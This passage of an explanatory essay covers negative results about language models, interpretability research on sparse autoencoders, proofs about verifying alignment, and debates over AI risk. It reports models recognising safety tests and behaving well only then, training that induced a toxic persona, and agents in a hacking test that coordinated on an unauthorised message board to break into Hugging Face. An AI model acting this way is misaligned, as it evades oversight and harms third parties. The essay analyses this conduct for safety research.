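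Other researchers built a system around the model instead of waiting for a better one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) starts from Apple's result. The system treats each move as a separate task, requests several answers and accepts one only when it has a clear lead over the others. It solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

Simplified arithmetic shows why this works. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. If it answers five times for each move and the majority decides, a move goes wrong only when at least three answers are wrong, which happens about once in 100 million moves if the errors are independent. The chance of a perfect solution is then about 99%. People divided the task into single moves, so the result does not show that a model would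 organise the work this way by itself.

### Two shorter cases

Several of the same Apple researchers had published *GSM-Symbolic* in October 2024. They turned 100 questions from a popular school arithmetic test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions and was usually lower than on the original questions. When they added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis in a basket were smaller than average, accuracy fell by up to 65%. OpenAI's o1-preview lost 17.5 points. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns and not reasoning formally.

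Irrelevant remarks have a large effect that is hard to dismiss, although some readers might take a remark about small kiwis as a hint. The variation between versions is weaker evidence, because the score of a model that gets 90% of such questions right will vary by about three points from one set of 100 to the next by chance alone. The researchers' conclusion also went further than the test supported, since a solver can be easily distracted and still reason.

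Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published *Hallucination is Inevitable* in January 2024. Their proof starts with a list of all possible models and a list of questions. It defines the correct answer to the first question as something the first model doesn't output, the correct answer to the second as something neither of the first two models outputs, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about infinitely many questions.

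The theorem that hallucination is inevitable is correct, but it applies to any computer program, not just to LLMs. It also counts every answer other than the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". In September 2025 Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues argued that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can decline to answer. They blamed hallucination on tests that give no credit for declining. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while one that admits ignorance has none. The two papers are compatible because they define hallucination differently. The second definition is closer to what users complain about, and the explanation that goes with it suggests a remedy, which is to change how tests are scored.

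### Did the papers affect money or direction?

Investment kept rising, so there is no decline to attribute to the limitation papers, though spending might have grown even faster without their criticism. The four largest American technology companies put over $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, Mint reported in *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex* (February 2026). They planned to spend about 77% more in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). These totals include buildings and equipment with uses other than language models.

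Unlike neural network researchers in the 1960s, LLM developers have many investors and paying customers, who can judge a model by whether it helps them in their work. A customer who uses a model to write software has little reason to stop because it cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 12 discs.

Research moved towards longer reasoning, tools and new tests, but the dates show that the limitation papers did not start these trends. Researchers published the "scratchpad", an early form of chain of thought, in 2021 and chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. Merrill and Sabharwal published their first proof in July 2022, and wrote that the success of chains of thought had motivated their second. OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside tools in March 2023 and released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. *GSM-Symbolic* followed in October 2024 and *The Illusion of Thinking*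 in June 2025.

The papers had a clearer influence on narrower questions. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites the depth limit as background for studying models that take extra steps internally instead of writing them out in words. The Tower of Hanoi became a standard test of long tasks. *LEAD* (2026), which proposes a way for models to recover from mistakes, uses it and Checker Jumping. As with vanishing gradients, the negative result came with a precise task, so researchers could quickly measure whether a fix worked.

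### How quickly experimental limits date

In ARC-AGI-2, a test released in March 2025, the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026, so the early score did not reflect a lasting limit on LLMs.

The rise doesn't show that every such limit will disappear as quickly. Developers can aim their training at a well-known test, and a model that does well on coloured grids may still fail elsewhere. But readers of a negative result should check which models the researchers used. By the time *Lost in Context* appeared at a conference in 2026, the two models that gave up most often were more than a year old.

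Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well within the range of their training data and badly outside it, so his case against LLMs does not depend on any one test. In his article on the Apple paper, he conceded that many people would also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but replied that a machine with general intelligence should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. He favours hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs. The growing use of tools by LLMs gives him some support, since an LLM that writes and runs a program for the Tower of Hanoi relies on an explicit algorithm. In September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was artificial general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

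LeCun, who helped to develop and revive neural networks, also thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of neural network. He calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He wants systems that learn to predict how the physical world changes, and has started a company to build them. He has long argued that a model that produces one token after another will eventually make a mistake, and that the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The table for the Tower of Hanoi uses the same calculation. It holds if nothing catches the errors, but the million-move system shows that checking each step can overcome the problem, at least where a task divides into small steps with definite answers.

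His broader claim is harder to test, because high scores on puzzles and mathematics do not show that a model understands the physical world as a person does. Specific limits are easier to track. Models still do poorly on some problems when they must answer without intermediate steps. GPT-5's failures on hard logic puzzles are well documented, but it came out in August 2025, and its successors may already solve some of those puzzles.

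## What happens when the negative result concerns a safety method?

The best documented recent case of a negative result about a safety method concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which try to split a network's internal activity into many features that people can interpret. A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 working on them. In March 2025 it reported that SAEs had performed worse than a much simpler method, and that improving them was no longer a priority.

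### How a sparse autoencoder works

As an LLM processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has activations. Each concept has its own direction, which is a pattern across the whole list, and only a few concepts are active at once.

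An SAE tries to find these directions. It is a small separate network whose single hidden layer is much wider than its input. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that convert 2,304 activations of a small Google model into 73,728 hidden units, known as latents. The first half of the SAE gives each latent a strength z, which is zero for most of them. The second half rebuilds the activations x from the latents' directions d and a constant b:

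x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of this loss over many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term of the SAE's loss is the error in rebuilding the activations, and the second is a penalty for using latents, weighted by λ. Suppose the activations are exactly 3 times a direction of length 1, and one latent, with activation z, has that direction. If λ is 1, the loss is (3 − z)² + z, which is lowest when z is 2.5, so the penalty makes the SAE understate the concept's strength. Newer designs avoid this. TopK, for example, drops the penalty and keeps the k strongest latents for each token.

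The loss doesn't reward a latent for matching a concept people would recognise. The disentanglement theorem implies that data alone can't reveal the true factors, so an SAE relies on the assumption that few concepts are active at once. Researchers work out what a latent responds to after training, usually by having an LLM describe the passages that activate it most.

### Why safety researchers invested in SAEs

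In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, showed that SAEs trained on small language models had latents for recognisable subjects, such as DNA sequences and legal terms. Other researchers soon trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4. Anthropic also released a version of Claude with a strengthened latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge.

Safety researchers hoped to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to check models for deception. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and badly afterwards, so its answers alone may not reveal what it would do. If an SAE could list all the concepts a model uses, an auditor could search the list for signs of deception, including kinds that nobody had thought to test for. This plan, sometimes called enumerative safety, works only if the list is nearly complete and the descriptions are accurate. Robert Wiblin,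 who interviewed the DeepMind team's leader, Neel Nanda, for the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that the number of people researching the inner workings of networks had grown from a handful to hundreds in five years.

Most work on SAEs tried to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team regretted relying on this measure. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful, and the team felt it had learned little about that in the first six months.

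### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, who ran the March 2025 test, reasoned that if SAEs found the concepts a model uses, they should help with a task people already cared about. The researchers chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Google's Gemma 2 model.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier much like a perceptron. It takes another network's activations as features and learns its weights from labelled examples. The researchers compared it with probes that used only one or a few latents.

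The researchers expected sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to do better than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, while a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this. They trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included types of jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) that did not appear in training. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

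The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and at least 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single latent could not fit even the training prompts. Probes using about 20 latents fit the training prompts and did well on similar new prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

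Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower when the SAEs had been trained further on chat data.

The SAEs also helped the researchers find a flaw in their dataset. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed such clues from the data before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

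Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" but would keep using SAEs as a tool. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and said they might return to this research if someone made progress on the main faults. One fault is absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. For instance, a latent for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" if another latent already represents snakes.

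### A wider test of probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had reported a broader comparison the month before, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. Two of its five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on DeepMind's test, so the studies aren't fully independent.

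The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of other probes would improve results on new data. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on a validation set. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes did not help on average when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. They also did worse than a standard linear probe when some labels were wrong, and often when the test data differed from the training data.

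A latent that seems clear can be misleading. One latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms represented the English phrase "living room" rather than a kind of room. It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 on French translations, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used the whole prompt instead of just the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still used only the last token. When those probes could also use the whole prompt, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Similarly, an SAE latent revealed many mislabeled sentences in a standard grammar test, but an ordinary linear probe could find them too.

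The study also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues did not claim that their results settled the value of SAEs in general. They acknowledged that even a list of a model's true concepts might give probes only a small advantage.

### Random networks and known features

Probing measures whether SAEs are useful. Two other studies tested whether the usual quality scores show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

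In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. An LLM wrote a description of each latent and then used it to judge which words in new passages would activate that latent. If a description allows accurate predictions, the latent counts as interpretable. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, although a random network has learned nothing about language.

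The likely reason is that text consists of distinct, recurring words, and a random network preserves much of that structure. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained networks, but not in random ones. So SAEs detect something that training adds, but the standard score does not measure it.

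Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial activations, so they knew which directions the SAEs should find. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each example. In the more realistic version, where some directions appeared far more often than others, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

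These figures depend heavily on the set-up. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another artificial test in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 latents per example but only 23.4% when it kept 50. A developer working on a real model doesn't know how many concepts are active at once, so can't tell which setting is right. In Korznikov and colleagues' realistic version, the SAEs mostly found the most common directions, which is the most worrying detail for safety. If a model rarely plans to deceive anyone, an SAE could miss that concept and still rebuild most of the model's activity.

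Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs on real models with versions that had some parts held at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for probing, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. But in one version, each direction could turn by up to about 37° from its random starting point. A direction that turns this far towards a true concept has a similarity of about 0.6 to it, where 1 is identical, so it may have learned a good deal. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it does not prove that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

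### Does poor probing show poor decomposition?

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected to DeepMind's conclusion about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activity perfectly into understandable concepts, probes that use a few of those concepts might not do better on unfamiliar data. In his view, the experiment tested a broader claim about interpretability, that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of concepts. He had seen little reason to expect this.

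For example, a model might represent harmful intent through hundreds of concepts that each hint at it, such as secrecy, weapons and flattery, rather than through a single concept. A perfect SAE would separate them all, but a probe limited to 20 of them would miss most of the hints, while a linear probe could use them all. The DeepMind researchers considered this possibility and wrote that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should outperform a linear probe.

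Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of the reasons he had changed his mind. Attempts to use SAEs for other tasks, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model, had also failed, and the few successes seemed contrived. He would have accepted a narrow loss to linear probes, but thought the size of the gap meant that the SAEs had missed the right concept, or that there was no such concept to find.

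Marks is right that the probing experiment can't distinguish a bad decomposition from a task that doesn't suit sparse probes. The information missing from the reconstructed activations is harder to dismiss, as is the latent that recognised living rooms only in English. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of concepts should be much less optimistic. He had never needed such a list, because he thought that if interpretability could ever be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should already help.

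### Later uses

Later work supports a smaller role for SAEs. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers studied why training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. They used an SAE to compare the model before and after this training, and found a latent for a toxic persona that helped predict and control the bad behaviour. A linear probe could not simply have replaced the SAE, because probes are trained on labelled examples and nobody had supplied any for that persona.

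Nanda (2025) made a similar distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said SAEs were "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers had not expected, but that simple methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided an example of the second kind of task. Anthropic's safety tests found no misaligned behaviour in it, because the model had become good at recognising tests. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this method, which needed only one pair of prompts.

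### One team's decision or a field-wide shift?

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a network. It now starts from a safety problem, looks for a measurable version of it in current models, and tries the simplest methods first. The team said that without testing SAEs on practical tasks, it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about them with any confidence. The negative results therefore contributed to the change of direction, though the team also had new opportunities, because recent models showed behaviour that earlier ones had not, such as recognising when they were being tested.

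A company can stop trying to improve a method and still supply it to people who find it useful. DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for other researchers to use, in 2024 and followed it with Gemma Scope 2, whose technical paper is cited in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a post by a researcher who blogs as agarriga, calls DeepMind's announcement the apparent turning point in opinion. Other laboratories made different choices. The post says that a group led by Lee Sharkey gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and began to decompose networks' weights instead of their activations. Anthropic used methods related to SAEs to trace how Claude plans a line of verse or does arithmetic, and published the work within days of DeepMind's announcement, too soon for either to have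 influenced the other.

Agarriga also reports hearing people say that SAEs don't work and imply that it would be better to study something else, and considers this an overcorrection. The post is good evidence that the verdict had spread beyond DeepMind and lost some of its qualifications, but it doesn't show how many researchers changed topics.

Publication figures show no collapse. Of the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed, 18 date from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, which was not yet over. They selected the studies and dated each by its published version, so they warn that the counts don't measure the field's growth. Some of the 2026 papers may describe work that began before March 2025. For new projects, they advise starting with a simpler method if the target is known and using an SAE to explore, which is close to DeepMind's view.

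Investors didn't immediately turn away from interpretability either. In April 2025 Goodfire, a start-up that had built products on SAEs, announced $50 million in new funding, with Anthropic among the investors. The investors may have agreed to the deal before DeepMind's announcement, and a company can change its methods after raising money. Total grants for interpretability would also reveal little about funding for SAEs, since a laboratory could spend the same grant on linear probes instead.

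The evidence so far fits a change of priorities at one influential laboratory and lower expectations elsewhere, but not a general retreat. DeepMind's team did not control other groups' budgets the way ARPA did for much of American AI in the 1960s. The team also had an alternative that already worked and needed few resources, so it could drop SAE research without giving up on the safety problem.

### Proofs that nobody can verify alignment

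Some authors claim, much more generally, that it is mathematically impossible to check whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it will act as people intend. They usually rely on Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever send a forbidden message. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P with its messages blocked and then sends the forbidden message. Q sends it exactly when P finishes, so checking Q would show whether P finishes.

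In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this kind of argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They argued that containing a superintelligent program safely would require a procedure to decide whether running it would harm people, and that no procedure can decide this for all programs.

Rice's theorem is correct, but it only rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, and engineers can choose which programs to build. A cautious checker could accept only programs that contain no instruction to send messages. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve one that sends the forbidden message. Programmers already design larger programs with verification in mind. A team in Australia wrote seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, with a proof in mind, and in 2009 the team completed a proof that the code does what its specification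 requires.

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply directly to a transformer that answers in one pass, because it always finishes after a fixed number of operations. If the model accepts prompts of up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, someone could in principle test every prompt. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of the full length, so testing them all is impossible in practice, but this is because of the computation required rather than undecidability. An LLM agent that could run forever with unlimited memory would be closer to the theorem's setting, but the theorem would again not apply directly if the agent's steps and memory were limited.

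Results about how much computation verification takes are more relevant to real networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of networks built from the type of unit AlexNet used is NP-complete. The same paper presented a program that verified several properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units, far fewer than an LLM has. As with Blum and Rivest's theorem about training, worst-case hardness did not rule out success on useful examples, though nobody has shown that such methods work on the largest models.

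A checkable design would still need a precise definition of what to check. An engineer can specify that a program never sends a certain message, but nobody has written a comparably precise definition of harm to people. This serious difficulty is independent of Rice's theorem.

These proofs have probably not redirected much research. Turing's and Rice's theorems were standard material in computer science long before AI safety research began, so specialists have little reason to change their plans when a paper applies them to AI. We also can't compare the field before and after the theorems, as we can with DeepMind's work before and after March 2025. The most visible influence is on individual proposals. In 2025, Gabriel Melo and colleagues cited Rice's theorem as a reason to build AI systems from parts already proved to be aligned, and to require that the systems always halt, instead of checking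 arbitrary models afterwards.

Despite the impossibility proofs, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency allotted £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour in particular uses. Rice's theorem does not rule out this aim, because it did not require a method that works for every possible program.

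## Do limits on what AI can do change work on AI risk?

Many AI safety researchers fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. They usually expect such systems to come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do anything a person can. If large language models (LLMs) can never become AGI, governments might worry less, safety researchers might study something else, and people who know what LLMs lack might decide not to publish it.

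### Does a limit on LLMs make severe risk distant?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander rejects a popular argument that LLMs can never be AGI, so AGI needs a new approach and is too far away to worry about. LeCun has come close to this view. In May 2024, just after a senior safety researcher left OpenAI, he wrote on X that people needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they urgently worked out how to control AI systems smarter than themselves.

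This conclusion follows only if nobody overcomes the limit soon, and the time researchers took to overcome past limits varied widely. The report that introduced backpropagation to most researchers came out in 1985, 16 years after the perceptron proofs, but LSTM came only six years after Hochreiter's analysis of vanishing gradients. Chains of thought were already in use when Merrill and Sabharwal proved what a transformer cannot do without them. Researchers overcame all these limits, so the cases don't show how likely researchers are to overcome a new one.

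The argument also assumes that no other kind of model will succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that LLMs have a 40% chance of leading to AGI within 20 years, that all other approaches together have a 10% chance, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.6 × 0.9) = 46%

If a convincing negative result halves the chance for LLMs from 40% to 20%, the total falls from 46% to 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%. The total falls by less than half because the result concerns only LLMs. Even a proof that ruled out LLMs completely would leave the 10% chance from other approaches.

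The two chances are probably not independent. If LLMs fall short, some of their funding and researchers may move to other approaches. If this raises the chance for those approaches from 10% to 15%, the combined chance is 32% instead of 28%. But a limit that applied to all neural networks would lower both chances.

Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate how soon a new approach might arrive. This rule of thumb says that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In one common version, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(t + T). The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives about a 25% chance of an advance as important as deep learning within five years. Many people who expect LLMs to become AGI think this will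 take about five years.

The calculation uses only the age of the current approach, so it's a weak basis for a forecast. It also estimates the chance of a major advance, which might fall well short of AGI even if it were as important as the transformer. But Alexander is right on the more modest point that someone who believes AGI needs one more breakthrough still has to explain why it must be decades away.

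AI winters, when progress stalled, are another reason for doubt. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with a critic that progress was not guaranteed to continue, but replied that this was "the wrong threshold", since people prepare for many dangers that may never arrive.

### Does danger require general intelligence?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack is consistent with Marcus and LeCun's view that these agents are not AGI, but it shows that such systems can do real harm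 whether or not they are AGI. Whether they could cause a catastrophe remains a matter of judgement.

Oman Observer's *How GPT-5 surprised me* summarises a paper by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that the outside world will act as "a speed limit" on AI. Electricity took decades to show up in productivity statistics, and a model that does well on the bar exam still can't replace a lawyer. This reassurance does not depend on a flaw in LLMs, so a better model would not refute it. But it applies better to benefits and job losses, which depend on businesses adopting AI, than to hacking, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to wait for organisations to change how they work.

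Several critics of the claims made for LLMs still worry about harm. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, blames warnings of imminent AGI for making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. Yet he wants society to work much harder on AI safety and thinks even 10 to 20 years would not be a lot of time to prepare. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates about what AI is already doing. It treats doubts about AGI as a reason to pay more attention to present harms. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, is less sceptical and thinks LLMs may transform society, but he points out that they "are already harming people today".

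These critics disagree with people who fear superintelligence about which harms matter most and how soon they will come, but mostly agree with them that AI needs more regulation or more safety work. Not all sceptics of LLMs conclude, as reassured officials would like, that these measures are less necessary.

### Does safety work on LLMs lose its value?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that a limit on LLMs would make the risk different and probably worse. He expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at essentially everything) to come from a simpler and much more powerful learning method that nobody has discovered yet, rather than from LLMs. He cites the human cortex as evidence that such a method exists.

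Byrnes thinks the new method would need so little computing power that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train it. A small group could then build it without a data centre, which makes him pessimistic about current efforts to delay or regulate AGI. Rules that apply only to very large training runs, for example, would not cover it. He also thinks such a system would look irrelevant until it was almost finished. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less. Safety researchers would therefore have to prepare before the new method seemed worth their attention.

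Byrnes studies how the brain's algorithms work and how to make AI with similar algorithms safe. He estimates that over 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from LLMs to superintelligence. If he is right, they outnumber everyone else by more than 19 to 1, whereas in the illustration above, LLMs were only four times as likely as other approaches to produce AGI. That would suggest that the other approaches get too little attention. Ease of testing may justify some of this imbalance, because researchers can test a safety method on an LLM today, while work on a system that does not exist may rest on wrong guesses about it.

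Critics of Byrnes reply that a weak version of any new method will come before a strong one, and that developers will combine it with LLMs. Chess and Go programs, for example, took years to go from playing like decent humans to playing like the best. Byrnes answers that a half-finished version of his method would do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so it would give no warning. Neither side can test this yet, because the method is hypothetical. If LLMs discover the method, as some of his critics expect, the safety of LLMs will matter even if they never become superintelligent.

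Some safety work would survive a change of model class better than other work. Monitoring written chains of thought would be useless for a model that does its intermediate reasoning internally. Sparse autoencoders need only a network's activations, so they might transfer to other neural networks. Security at AI companies and plans for responding to incidents depend even less on how a model works. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. If so, researchers could reuse a good deal of current work.

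Byrnes does not try to recruit people who work on LLM safety. He wrote that he would feel bad about dissuading them, because far too few people do that work already and he might be wrong about LLMs. His own choice of topic is well documented, but funders that have moved safety money for the same reason are harder to find.

### Should researchers publish what a model lacks?

When a reader asked Byrnes to explain why LLMs would not reach AGI, he gave only some of his reasoning, in part because he did not want to correct people who were trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible. If they are working on the wrong method, a persuasive explanation might lead them to the right one.

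The history of machine learning gives some support to the worry that publishing a negative result about LLMs could bring a dangerous system closer. The papers that introduced LSTM, more expressive graph networks and the system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi all cite a negative result as a motivation. But none of those repairs produced a dangerous system, so it is an inference that a result about LLMs would bring one closer.

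Some negative results are much more useful to developers than others. A paper reporting that a model fails at a puzzle gives developers a problem to work on, while an analysis of why it fails may show them how to design a model that succeeds. The case for withholding explanations is therefore stronger than the case for withholding test scores.

Publishing a model's limits helps hospitals and companies, which need to know where it fails before they rely on it, and regulators, who need the same information to set sensible rules. Outsiders can also check a published claim, but Byrnes gives only part of his argument, so his readers can't properly assess it and have less reason to change their own safety work.

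Keeping a negative result secret may also delay its discovery only briefly, since other people often find the same thing. Two groups published the limit on message passing in October 2018, so if one had kept quiet, the field would have learned of it at most a few weeks later. Neural network researchers of the 1960s knew that they needed a way to train hidden layers long before they had one. Alexander suspects that AI companies already have plenty of ideas for replacing LLMs and won't risk pursuing them while larger LLMs keep improving. If so, progress on a replacement depends mainly on whether companies are willing to bet on one, and a convincing negative result could make them more willing even if it contained no new idea.

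No experiment has compared progress with and without publication, but the historical cases suggest that most researchers should publish most of the limits they find. They also suggest that the decision is hard in the rare case where a researcher knows what a model class is missing, knows how to supply it, and has reason to think nobody else is close.

### How officials used GPT-5's reception

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people had expected a large step towards AGI, but the launch went badly. The software that chose which version of the model answered each question was faulty, and OpenAI abruptly removed older models that people liked. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* reports that more than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring one of them back. He thought GPT-5 was only marginally better than earlier models in some uses and worse in others.

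The following Saturday, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post. Sacks argued that the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and the models were becoming more specialised, whereas doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs the blog, agreed. He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios.

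Sacks's observations were good evidence that no company had yet pulled far ahead, but weaker evidence about how capable AI would become, since several companies can reach a dangerous level at about the same time. He acknowledged that the situation could change. His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, calling the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", as quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Krishnan's claim did not rest on a proof. Sacks did not cite Apple's paper from two months earlier or any other limitation result, or mention GPT-5 by name.

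GPT-5 also did better on tests than its reception suggested. Within days, Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that the model fitted METR's trend in time horizons exactly. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5's at 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, more than four times as long, though METR considers its tests unreliable above that length. A long time horizon does not guarantee useful work. METR had found that early-2025 agents often wrote code that ran correctly but that people could not use without changes.

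Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* partly explains why GPT-5's reception didn't match its test results. Commentators compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, but they had compared GPT-4 with much older models. Smaller, more frequent releases can make steady progress feel like a slowdown.

The newsletter Transformer feared that GPT-5's launch would give people like Sacks a false sense of security. But Sacks had already said in a May 2025 podcast, before the launch, that people were hyping the risk of losing control of AI beyond the evidence, although he accepted that it was a legitimate worry. The quotation comes from *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), published by the partisan website Freedom Bunker, but it still shows that GPT-5 gave Sacks a new argument for his opinion and could not have caused it.

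David Sacks's opposition to regulating AI changed little after systems became more capable. In August 2025 he called AGI overhyped. In September 2026 he told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He now argued that companies could manage the risks and that a pause would let China race ahead. That November he warned that Democrats would build a censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). His view of what AI could do had changed far more than his opposition to regulation, so the limits he saw in AI were probably never his main reason for opposing it. He is also a venture capitalist who has invested in technology companies.

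### How forecasts moved

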